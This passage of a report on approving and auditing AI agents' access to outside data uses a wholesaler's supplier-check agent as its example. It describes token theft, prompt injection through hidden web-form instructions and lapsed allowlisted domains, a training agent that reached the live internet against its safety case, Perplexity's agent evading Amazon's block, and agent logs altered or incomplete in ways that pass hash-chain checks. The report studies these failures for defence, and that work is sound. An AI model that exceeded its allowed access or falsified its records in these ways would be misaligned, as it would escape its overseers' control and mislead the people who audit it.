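By checking at the time of connection, the wholesaler learns who holds the credential, who owns the destination and what the software does. Any of these can change later while the connection keeps working.

In the Drift case, a thief obtained the tokens and began using them by 8 August 2025. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled them on 20 August. An annual review would have had about a 3% chance of falling within those 12 days, and reviewers would probably have checked whether the company still needed Drift, not who was using its token. Cloudflare could not have reacted in time either. The Record reports that the thief took Cloudflare's data between 12 and 17 August, and that Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare on 23 August.

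Central controls such as Enterprise-Managed Authorization make it easier to cut off a connection, but somebody first has to notice the problem, and checks during use can help with that. Salesforce could have checked each request's origin against a list of allowed origins, as Okta's settings required, or raised an alarm when a chat agent began exporting records in bulk. Larsen and colleagues note that the thief deleted the export jobs but that the logs survived, so customers who monitored their logs still had evidence to find.

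The owner of an approved destination can also change. Okta describes ForcedLeak, a flaw that Noma Security found in Salesforce's AI agents in 2025. Hidden instructions in a web form could make an agent send out customer data, and the allowlist still included a domain whose registration had expired. Anyone could buy that domain for $5 and receive data at a trusted address. An allowlist enforced by ordinary code offers no protection when a listed destination no longer belongs to the approved organisation.

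The supplier-check agent would be especially exposed to this. Its allowlist might contain 2,000 suppliers' websites, and a supplier that goes out of business may stop paying for its domain. A stranger could then buy the domain and post reassuring accounts or hidden instructions there. The agent would be most likely to visit such a site when the supplier's other records looked worrying. The wholesaler should remove former suppliers from the list promptly and stop the agent from visiting any site whose registered owner has changed.

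A supplier may also stop maintaining its software. NIST describes the Slack connector as deprecated, and Okta reports that Anthropic archived it instead of fixing it. A company that had already connected it could keep running its own copy with the flaw. Companies should therefore reopen a sign-off when a supplier ends support, just as they do when the records company changes its terms.

How often to repeat a check depends on how quickly the fact being checked can change and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The wholesaler can check the token, the destination and the daily limit on every call, because software does this in milliseconds. It might check domain ownership daily and connector maintenance monthly. The operations director still needs to consider once a year whether the purpose justifies the connection.

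### When nobody had authorised the access

In OpenAI's September incident, an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web but reached the live internet and sent a question to a public chatbot. There was no grant to review or credential to cancel. An approval gate would have helped only if the agent's request had passed through it.

OpenAI had written a safety case for the work, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". It also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The network restriction failed, but the monitoring worked. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that it detected the behaviour within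 15 minutes, that a person began to investigate three minutes later, and that the company stopped the run after two and a half hours.

Two and a half hours is a long time for an agent. The supplier-check agent would make 6,250 calls in that time if it spread its 10,000 calls evenly over the four hours from 01:00 to 05:00.

OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It also added blocks at two independent layers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's current containment measures. Frontier models are trained without live internet access, and OpenAI continually tests the barriers using its strongest models. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. A central control can also stop a research model's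 output within 35 seconds of a stop order. At the wholesaler's rate, the agent would make about 24 calls in that time, but the 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act.

The wholesaler's sign-off specifies a route from one server to one address, and similarly assumes that the server can reach no other. The network administrator should test this every day by trying to reach a forbidden address from the agent's server. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documents should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a document is most useful if each assumption in it has a test and a named person who acts when the test fails.

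A model that has permission to use the internet can still send the wrong information to the wrong place. When OpenAI's staff start using a model outside the research environment, it can reach the internet, Slack and the company's source code, and OpenAI applies different controls. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company then pays particular attention to attempts to send confidential information to unapproved destinations.

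### The reply that these are faults of implementation

Defenders of connection-level approval can reply that each failure had a specific cause that could be fixed. Salesloft failed to protect its customers' tokens, Microsoft's filters had gaps, and the Slack connector allowed previews that it could have switched off. On this view, companies should fix their software and keep the existing approval process, because approving every query would remain a burden long after the faults were fixed.

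The reply is strongest for Salesloft Drift. Stolen credentials are an old problem with well-known remedies, and restricting IP addresses was enough to protect Okta. Microsoft also fixed the EchoLeak vulnerability before any known theft.

That argument is weaker for agents that read outside text. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) counts EchoLeak among similar attacks in a dozen products and attributes it to the lethal trifecta. Infosecurity Magazine likewise describes the underlying design flaws as typical of assistants that retrieve documents to answer questions. If different companies keep making the same mistake, the wholesaler should expect its own supplier to make it too. Token theft also recurred, and Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that attackers compromised Gainsight, another business application, from late October 2025 and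 reused valid tokens to enter its customers' Salesforce accounts.

The wholesaler can also do little to inspect a supplier's implementation before it signs. It can ask how the supplier stores tokens, but asking won't uncover flaws that nobody has found yet. Cloudflare accepted responsibility for its choice of tools even though the breach began at another company. Limits that the wholesaler enforces itself, such as restrictions on which fields may leave the purchasing database, continue to work when a supplier's safeguards fail.

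Even with a perfect implementation, the agent could still query the records service about the March order. Approving the connection is therefore enough only if something else determines what can pass through it, as the nightly program's code does.

### What published failures leave out

The known cases show that connection-level approval can fail, and how, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them because companies rarely announce that an approved connection worked properly. The figure of 700 organisations doesn't provide a rate either, since it counts those potentially affected and leaves out similar connections that ran safely.

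The missing cases also make the four approaches hard to compare. Okta's blocked attack became public because Okta investigated it and chose to describe it. Other companies may have stopped the same thief with short-lived tokens or vigilant staff without reporting it. Fixed rules do well in the table partly because researchers and investigators tend to explain a failure by naming the technical rule that would have prevented it.

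Published reports also leave out failures that nobody notices. A stolen password may eventually lead to a visible theft, but a records company that uses a wholesaler's queries to infer its plans has no reason to report doing so. The wholesaler might only notice that a supplier had become less willing to negotiate, and probably wouldn't connect this with a query.

The wholesaler can collect better evidence about its own system, including the uneventful queries that published reports omit. Each month, the security team could take a random sample of 200 completed queries and have a buyer judge whether each one sent more than the task required. If the buyer found none that did, the true rate would probably be below 1.5%, assuming the buyer didn't miss any.

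## Whether the owner of the source must agree

The operations director can accept the risk that the supplier list will leak, but only the records company can grant access to its computers. The wholesaler's internal legal review can only determine whether the records company has granted it.

The subscription contract settles this question for the nightly program. The question is harder when an agent uses a person's own account. For example, a buyer with a login to a trade-credit website might ask an agent to check a supplier there. The buyer may use the site, but its owner has not agreed to access by agents. *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a US lawsuit over an agent that shops in customers' Amazon accounts, concerns whether the customer's permission is enough.

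### Access "without authorization" in US law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorised access. It is a criminal law, but companies that suffer losses can also sue under it.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant used a valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that the sergeant had not exceeded authorised access, because the login covered that part of the database whatever the reason for the search. The majority treated access as either allowed or not allowed, but left open whether a contract can set that limit or only a technical barrier can. By this reasoning, an employee who used the wholesaler's records login to investigate a neighbour would probably breach the contract but would not be hacking.

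In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, hiQ Labs had copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs, and LinkedIn told it to stop. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the CFAA probably does not cover pages that anyone can read without a login. But a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, which banned scraping, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a ban on further copying.

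An older Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), is closer to the situation of an agent. Power ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks, and Facebook users had given it access to their accounts. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP addresses, but Power continued from other addresses. The court held that the users' permission was not enough once Facebook had expressly refused access. It compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then walks into the bank with a shotgun, where the bank can refuse entry despite the friend's consent.

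### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose optional Assistant can shop for a customer who has logged in to Amazon. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Comet runs on the customer's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The Assistant takes screenshots of the pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. In a submission supporting Perplexity, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), the digital rights group EFF and four other organisations told the appeals court that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

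In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately preventing it from identifying the agent and so interfering with its efforts to manage security risks. It also objected that Perplexity's terms allowed Perplexity to collect passwords and payment methods while disclaiming responsibility for data security. Amazon sued in November under the CFAA and a similar California law. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. If so, Perplexity knew that Amazon objected, as Power had known that Facebook did.

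Perplexity replied that customers' login details stay on their own computers and that Amazon was more interested in showing them advertisements (Insurance Journal, 2025). Amazon has a commercial interest in the outcome because it is developing its own shopping assistants. In court, Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. Amazon answered that an agent does much more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

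Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 district court judge Maxine Chesney, relying on *Power Ventures*, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and cancelled it on 4 August.

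The appeals judges reasoned that the CFAA punishes a person who accesses a computer, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it was the customer who accessed Amazon. Following *Van Buren*, they took access to mean entering a system or part of one, and held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions was not by itself entry. The California claim failed for the same reason. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) adds that the judges worried about exposing ordinary customers to criminal liability for using an agent.

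The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these two claims, and it expressly left other claims and other facts open. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. The case then continued in the district court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) describes an amended complaint, filed on 21 September, in which Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal because the August ruling depends on the evidence about how Comet works. If Perplexity's servers did enter Amazon's, Perplexity's position would be much closer to Power's.

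### What a user's permission does not settle

Perplexity's argument is convincing on hacking. The customer has a valid account and could make the same purchase by hand. If owners could make it a crime to use any tool they dislike, they could also forbid password managers and screen readers. But Amazon objects partly to Perplexity's continuing role in the transaction, since Perplexity's servers choose the Assistant's next step. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented in McCarthy's post, expects courts to look closely at how much a supplier does for its users, and warns that at some undefined point the supplier may become the one legally responsible.

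Goldman also asks how the ruling affects users. If the user is the one who accesses the site, the owner may have a claim against them. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon used those terms in September against Muse, Meta's AI assistant. According to Constantin, customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions the customers had accepted. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon argued that apps that buy for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, just as food delivery apps should respect a restaurant's. It also objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use passwords without seeing them.

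The wholesaler's legal position therefore depends partly on where its agent runs. If the agent works in a buyer's browser, as Comet does, the buyer is probably the one accessing the site. The overnight check runs on the wholesaler's own server with no buyer involved, so the wholesaler is both user and operator and cannot rely on someone else's permission. If an outside supplier hosts the agent and its servers connect directly to the site, the August ruling may not protect that supplier. In all three arrangements, the site's owner may still have a claim for breach of contract against anyone who accepted its terms.

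### Permissions and signals

Owners control the use of their data in several ways, and only some of these give the wholesaler permission.

| Instrument | What the owner does with it | Does it grant permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or API terms | Sets who may query, by what method and for what purpose | Yes, within those limits |
| Data licence | Sets what a customer may do with the answers | Yes, for the listed uses of the data |
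| Terms on a public website | Allows some uses and forbids others, often including automated tools | Sometimes |
| robots.txt | Asks crawlers to stay away from certain pages | No, it signals a wish |
| Rate limit | Slows or refuses calls above a set number | No, a call below the limit may still breach the contract |
| Signed identification | Checks which operator sent a request | No, but the owner can use it to decide |

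The licence needs rechecking when an agent replaces the nightly program. The program only stored each answer, but an agent passes it to a language model, which may run on another company's servers. A licence that forbids sharing records with third parties might rule this out. A licence may also forbid machine analysis or redistribution. If it forbids redistribution, the agent could not post a director's details in a channel that the wholesaler shares with its haulage contractor.

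A robots.txt file publicly lists crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) and the pages they should avoid. Compliance is voluntary, and the technical standard for these files, published in 2022, states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". Amazon has added two of OpenAI's programs to its file, including the one that fetches live information to answer a user's question, but EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that the programs can ignore the request. Amazon's own crawlers follow only some of the conventions. Amazon tells website owners that they do not support the crawl-delay instruction to wait between requests.

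Robots.txt also works badly against agents that browse like people, because a site names a crawler by the label the crawler sends. Manic (2026) observes in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Muse sent Amazon no label. Although compliance is voluntary, the file can still have legal effect. Under EU copyright law, an owner can opt out of an exception for text and data mining by publishing a machine-readable reservation, and some owners use robots.txt for this. The wholesaler should treat such a file as a refusal even where no law requires it to, since ignoring a clear objection would weaken its position in any later dispute.

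Labels have another weakness, which is that any program can copy them. Web Bot Auth, a project at the Internet Engineering Task Force, would replace the label with a cryptographic signature:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address.
2. The agent signs parts of each request with the secret key, including the name of the site and an expiry time, and states where to find the public key.
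3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. A copied signature soon expires and does not work on a different site.
4. The site applies its own policy, which may be to allow the request, limit it, charge for it or refuse it.

Signatures would have let Amazon tell a declared shopping agent from an ordinary customer without guessing. They would also let an owner admit the agents it trusts and block the rest. A signature identifies the operator, but it does not prove that a customer consented or that the query has a proper purpose. Operators also have little reason to sign if owners use the signatures mainly to block them, so the method depends on owners offering something in return.

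### Open banking

European banks already deal with outside software that acts for their customers. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a budgeting app can read a customer's bank account as follows:

1. The company behind the app registers with a national financial regulator, which requires it to hold insurance against claims.
2. The customer gives the company explicit consent to read particular accounts.
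3. The company's software connects to the bank with a certificate that states its name, its registration number and the services it may provide.
4. The customer proves their identity to the bank, usually with two separate factors such as a password and a phone.
5. The company reads the balances and transactions. When the customer is not present, it may do so up to four times a day unless the bank agrees to more.
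6. The customer proves their identity again at least every 180 days, or access stops.

The bank cannot require the company to sign a contract first. It may refuse access only for documented reasons connected with fraud or unauthorised use, and it must report any refusal to the regulator. For payment accounts, legislators therefore put the customer's permission above the bank's wishes, but only for companies that identify themselves and are regulated. Before these rules, many apps logged in with the customer's password, much as Amazon suspects Muse of doing.

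Much of this design would suit agents. It checks the customer's consent and the caller's identity separately, and it sets an expiry date. The limit of four visits a day reflects the greater risk when nobody is watching, as in the overnight supplier check. A trade-credit website could offer buyers' agents the same kind of access, with its own limits.

The legal basis for open banking does not carry over to agents, because no regulator licenses them in this way and the directive does not oblige a shop or a records service to admit them. A bank customer is also asking for information about their own account, whereas the records company is selling a database it compiled. Open banking requests also have a standard form, so a bank knows what it will be asked to release, but a source that takes questions in an agent's own words does not.

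### From one contract to open web search

The legal reviewer of the nightly program had one contract to read. If the agent may search the web, it could reach thousands of owners with different terms, most of whom the wholesaler has never dealt with. Before sign-off, the reviewer must establish:

- **What the search provider permits.** Its contract may forbid storing results or passing them to a language model. Permission to receive a list of results does not include permission to copy the pages they link to.
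- **Whose computer opens the pages.** The answer affects whether the wholesaler, a buyer or the agent's supplier is responsible for the access.
- **Which terms bind the wholesaler.** A site's terms are more likely to bind a company that opened an account or clicked to accept them than one that read a public page.
- **Which pages need a login.** Under *hiQ*, public pages carry much less risk in the US. The agent should not create accounts or borrow a buyer's password to get past a login.
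- **How an owner can refuse.** The agent should identify itself honestly, obey robots.txt and stop when a site blocks it. Someone at the wholesaler must also receive letters of objection and be able to add a site to the list of forbidden destinations the same day.
- **What the wholesaler may keep.** Copyright, database rights and privacy law can restrict the storage of a page that the agent was free to read.
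- **Which country's law applies.** The US cases do not bind a British court. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised unless the person has the right to control it or has consent from someone who does.

The reviewer cannot read the terms of every site on the web, but can reduce the number that matter. The wholesaler already has a contract with each of its 2,000 suppliers, so at the next renewal it could add a clause allowing its agent to read the supplier's website. For news, it could subscribe to a licensed database whose terms cover machine use. The agent would then need the open web only for unusual cases, and the reviewer could limit it to reading public pages, visiting any one site only a few times, and copying only the facts the buyer needs.

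## Whether the record matches what the agent did

A limit on what the agent may send or buy helps only if the software applies it and somebody can check afterwards that it did. When the purchasing manager refuses a credit report, the approval gate records the refusal, but a fault elsewhere might cause the software to order the report anyway. The software might also fail to order a report that the manager approved. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of failure in language models, in the frameworks used to build agents, and in published workflows.

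### Stopping what is refused and finishing what is approved

Deng and colleagues hold that an approval system must meet two requirements. "Refusal safety" means that no refused action may take effect, even if the agent later reverses it. "Bounded authorization completeness" means that the agent must finish every approved action within a set number of steps, provided the action is still possible and its conditions still hold.

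An auditor has to measure both whether an agent avoids refused actions and whether it completes approved ones, because an agent that does nothing avoids every refused action. In one comparison, a program that never acted avoided all 100 refused actions but completed none of the 100 approved ones. A program that always acted completed all the approved actions but also carried out all the refused ones.

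An agent's unfinished work consists of the actions that the latest decision authorises and the agent has not yet completed. If a manager approves buying reports on two suppliers and the agent has bought one, the other purchase remains. If the manager then withdraws approval for the second report, no work remains and the agent should stop.

A decision can lose its effect in three places. The model may never propose the approved action, the harness (the software that runs the agent and passes its calls to tools) may lose the action, or the workflow around the agent may not use the answer.

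| Test | Approved actions left unfinished | Refused actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Three models handling shop orders | 7 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| CrewAI, resuming after a pause | 336 of 672 | 0 of 672 |
| Google's ADK, two approvals in one reply | 1 of 2, in all nine trials | None reported |
| Public n8n workflows | None, because the researchers excluded workflows that failed this test | 4 of 59 |

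In the first test, GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 each handled 100 requests in a simulated shop, such as cancelling an order or changing an address. Each request ran twice from the same starting point, once with an approval and once with a refusal. The researchers used the shop's data to judge the results and ignored what the agents reported.

Some of the seven unfinished approvals were reasonable. For example, one agent found a price difference and asked the customer to confirm again. Others were mistakes. One agent cancelled the first of two orders, then asked again about the second, which the customer had already approved. When the prompt included a running list of approvals and completed work, each of the three models finished all 150 runs on a subset of 30 tasks. Without the list, GPT-6.1-Sol had finished 142 of 150 on those tasks, but the improvement came from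 too few tasks to rule out chance.

The observed failure rate of zero for refused actions is encouraging but imprecise. For each model, 100 refusals without a failure are consistent with a true rate of up to 3.7%. At 3.7%, if the purchasing manager refused ten requests a night, about one would go through every three nights.

CrewAI, a framework for building agents, had a scheduling fault. After a pause at certain points where parallel branches meet or divide, CrewAI still had the saved approval and business data but no longer listed the approved step as work to do. A repaired copy completed all 672 actions. The trials repeated 42 cases many times under conditions likely to expose faults, so CrewAI's users should not expect to lose half of their approvals.

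Google's ADK framework lost an action only when a person approved two parallel requests in one combined reply rather than separately. A purchasing manager who ticked two credit reports on a list and pressed "approve" once might therefore receive only one. The loss would do more harm if the manager had approved suspending two orders. Two other frameworks, OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangGraph, ran the same proposals without a comparable loss.

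n8n is a tool for building automated workflows, and its users publish many of their designs. Deng and colleagues found four workflows that acted after a refusal. Three of them sent a customer a reply, queued a video or published a social media post without ever testing whether the answer was yes or no. The fourth followed its path for refusals but then wrote "Approved" in the status field. All four passed a check that only looked for an approval step in the design, so an auditor who had merely inspected the diagrams would have missed the fault. The researchers chose workflows with approval steps they could interpret, and the four failures don't give a rate for company systems in general.

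### When conditions change after approval

An approval can also take effect after its conditions no longer hold. Deng and colleagues tested Agno, another framework, with simulated banking tools. A customer approved a transfer on condition that the account kept a certain reserve. While the transfer waited, another authorised payment reduced the balance. The transfer still went ahead and broke the condition in all four such trials with each model.

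In a second set of trials, the customer withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one. Agno carried out the first transfer before processing the new message, again in all four trials with each model. The customer's new message was in the conversation, but it had not cancelled the stored approval. The researchers had to adapt the set-up for two of the three models, so the trials are better evidence of how the fault arises than of how often it would occur.

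At the wholesaler, the manager might approve a credit report at 6 p.m. for an agent that resumes at 1 a.m. By then, another buyer may have bought the same report, or the supplier may have left. The gate should recheck the conditions and send the request in a single step, because something could change between the two.

Withdrawing an approval must also cancel every copy of it that the software has stored. A draft standard for agents, published through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026), forbids software from using a stored authorisation decision after receiving notice of a revocation.

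### What an auditor needs to check a claim

The wholesaler may tell a customer or an insurer that a manager approves every credit report the agent buys. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explain what would let an outsider check such a statement. It must specify four things before anybody looks at the evidence:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period it covers
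- the records that would settle it, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The wholesaler's claim can be checked if it states which actions it covers, which policy they had to meet and which records are the evidence. For example, it could claim that every paid report bought in October 2026 met version 7 of the query policy, and cite the gate's approvals and the network proxy's log. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. Once the claim is specific, a reviewer can find that the records support it, contradict it or leave it undecidable. An undecidable result should include the name of the missing record.

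Zhao and colleagues apply this approach to six common claims.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The agent in use is the one we documented | Versions of the model, tools, approval gate and policy in the run's log, matched with the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the other controls |
| Every external action is logged | The agent's log, matched in both directions with an independent record | Whether an action bypassed every recorded route |
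| A person approves every external transmission | A grant that a person approved in advance and that covers the exact content and recipient | What the person understood |
| The agent follows policy P | The policy version in force, applied to the evidence for the previous two claims | Whether it obeyed rules about meaning, such as "disclose nothing that identifies a person" |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures checked against information that another party holds, plus a record the agent does not write | Events that neither record covers |
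| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive privileges | The version tested, results for each data source beside a trivial baseline, and a repeatable run | Whether the result holds in a new deployment |

The baseline in the last row can change how a buyer reads a result. On the researchers' own benchmark, a set of rules for detecting excessive privileges scored 0.654 out of 1, compared with 0.601 for a rule that flagged every configuration.

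Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with invented records from a firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm's policy requires each external email with an attachment to have a grant that names the recipient and the file. A person must have approved the grant before the email went out. Four emails in March lead to different findings:

- For the first, the agent's log, the authorisation server's log and the mail gateway's log all agree, so the email met the policy.
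- For the second, someone clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log contains no grant. The email broke the policy.
- For the third, the agent's log names no grant and the firm lost the relevant server log during a storage migration. Nobody can tell whether a grant existed.
- The fourth appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's signed log. The account is shared, so the agent or a person may have sent it.

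The second email alone contradicts the claim about the whole of March. To support the claim, an auditor would have to match every email and have reason to believe the gateway recorded them all.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent's own log can never provide that support. Suppose the agent sent two approved emails in one possible history. In another, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, but the claim is true only in the first. A rule based only on the log must return the same verdict for both, so the only verdict that cannot be wrong is "undecidable". Signing the log does not change this, because the signature would be valid in both histories.

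### Reconciling the log with an independent record

Independent records are rare. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running agents and found that in all of them only the harness wrote the record. The best three kept a log that the harness could add to but not rewrite. The other thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check.

A common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry in the record contains a fingerprint calculated from the previous entry, so that a later edit breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues made the harness of the coding agent aider omit the model's reply from the record in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs because the harness had calculated it from the false entries.

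Records can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, left some of the model's tool calls out of its record in 19 of 28 runs. It accepts one tool call per turn. When a model made three calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. A log like that at the wholesaler would not show that the agent had tried to contact a forbidden source.

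Careful reading is not enough to establish whether a record matches what the agent did. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked readers whether somebody had changed the record.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

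Comparing the harness's record with a separate log worked much better. The researchers kept this log outside the harness's control. It covered the messages between the harness and the model, the programs the harness started and the files it changed. Software then searched for entries that appeared in only one of the two. On 84 new runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the software found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the unaltered records.

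The software made more errors in an earlier test. It found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records before the researchers added exceptions for harmless differences. All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes. A wholesaler that tried the software on supplier checks would probably have to deal with its own false alarms first.

Where the second log is written also affects what it can reveal. In one experiment, the researchers changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the harness's record. The log of messages to the model contained the same false result. The separate log of programs showed that the test had failed, and exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

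A faulty connector at the wholesaler could similarly turn "dissolved" into "active" before the agent received the answer. The agent's log and the log of its conversation with the model would then agree, but both would be wrong. The outbound proxy, which receives the answer directly from the records service, would have the correct version. It can serve as the second writer if it decrypts the traffic, the network team rather than the agent's developers runs it, and the agent has no other route out.

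The records company's usage log is a third account that nobody at the wholesaler controls. An IETF draft on auditing proposes a similar arrangement, in which each participant writes its own record and passes on information that links the records.

The security team has to match individual calls in the agent's log and the proxy's log by a shared identifier and compare their contents. Comparing totals is not enough, because even if each log lists 10,000 calls, one may lack a real call and contain an invented one. The team also needs a rule for harmless differences, such as a request the software sent twice because the first reply timed out.

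### The gap in the proposed minimum log

The IETF draft that forbids the use of revoked decisions began as Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, and an IETF working group has since adopted it. It requires logs that reveal tampering and sets out what each entry must contain. Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, lists the minimum as seven items:

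- the agent's authenticated identity
- the user or system it acts for, if there is one
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and the decision
- the time and an identifier that links related entries
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later revocation or corrective action, with its cause

Zhao and colleagues point out that the list includes the action but omits its arguments, the details that determine its effect. Under this minimum, an entry could record that the supplier-check agent, acting for a buyer, queried the records service at 10:42 and that the policy allowed the query. The entry would look the same whether the agent asked for a company's latest accounts or revealed the £400,000 order due in March.

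Published examples have the same gap. One agent log from Microsoft has fields for the action, the resource and the outcome, and separates what the agent did under its own identity from what it did with a person's access. It has a general field for extra data, but no named field for exact arguments. A separate tool lets the model write its own entries about its reasoning. These entries may help a developer, but an auditor should treat them as the agent's account of itself.

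Munoz proposes a signed record that contains a fingerprint of the exact request the policy allowed. A second record, made when the request goes out, contains a fingerprint of what the software sent. If an agent changed the supplier after approval, the two fingerprints would differ. But the fingerprints cover only the body of a web request, and a simple lookup usually puts the company number in the web address. To cover the address, the wholesaler would need an additional signature over the whole request, which Munoz describes as optional and the existing implementation does not yet produce.

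### A sample audit record

An outsider can use an audit record to establish what an agent did and on whose authority. The audit record covers a single query, while the sign-off record covers the whole connection. Suppose a buyer asks about the packaging supplier, and the agent proposes to buy a credit report.

| Field | Entry | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Query identifier | Q-0387, repeated in every other log | Approval gate |
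| User | P. Novak, buyer | Identity provider |
| Agent and model | Supplier-check agent 3.2, run 1187; exact model version; tool list 14 | Harness |
| Grant | G-52: paid reports on current suppliers, with approval, until 30 June 2027 | Authorisation server |
| Policy version | Supplier-query policy 7 | Approval gate |
| Approver | S. Okafor, purchasing manager, at 10:41:20, for this report at up to £40 | Authorisation server |
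| Exact arguments | Company number 99000417; full credit report; maximum price £40 | Outbound proxy |
| Destination | records.example, credit-report service | Outbound proxy |
| Time | 14 October 2026; sent 10:42:07, answered 10:42:09 | Outbound proxy |
| Result | Report received for £36; latest accounts seven months late; fingerprint of the full answer | Outbound proxy; the invoice confirms the price |
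| Later use | Summary sent to P. Novak at 10:44; order 4471 suspended on 15 October with S. Okafor's approval | Harness and purchasing system |

The authorisation server writes the approver's entry because a click in the agent's own window is weak evidence. The IETF draft states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and requires a link to a grant from the server. Even then, the entry proves only that someone signed in as S. Okafor approved the report, not that the manager read the request.

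For a routine lookup, the entry for the approver would name the policy rule that allowed the call. The entry for the grant should hold an identifier, never the access token, because anyone who obtained the log could use the token until it expired.

The last field is easy to leave out because the query has already finished. But if the records company later corrects an error about the packaging supplier, the field lets the wholesaler find order 4471 and reconsider the suspension. Without it, the purchasing team would have to search every decision it made that week.

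### Keeping the answer to a live query

An auditor can rerun a query on a fixed file and get the same answer, but a live source changes. The packaging supplier might file its late accounts on 20 October. An auditor who repeated the query in November would find the accounts in order and might conclude that the agent had invented the problem. The wholesaler therefore has to keep the original answer or a fingerprint of it.

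A full copy is more useful than a fingerprint because the auditor can read it. The auditor can use a fingerprint only to check whether a copy from elsewhere matches the one the agent received. If the records company keeps no dated copies, the auditor cannot recover the answer from the fingerprint. One advantage of a fingerprint is that a public time-stamping service can date it without seeing the contents.

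Complete copies also create risks, because the answers contain directors' names and the exact arguments duplicate the supplier list. Some companies avoid this by recording less. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance* explains that the security-decision events in the company's audit stream deliberately exclude tool arguments, prompts and model responses. This protects users' data, but those events alone could not show whether an agent had disclosed the March order.

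A fingerprint also doesn't always hide what it represents. An eight-digit company number has only 100 million possible values, so an ordinary computer can calculate all their fingerprints within minutes and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the number before calculating the fingerprint prevents this, as long as the wholesaler keeps the random value secret.

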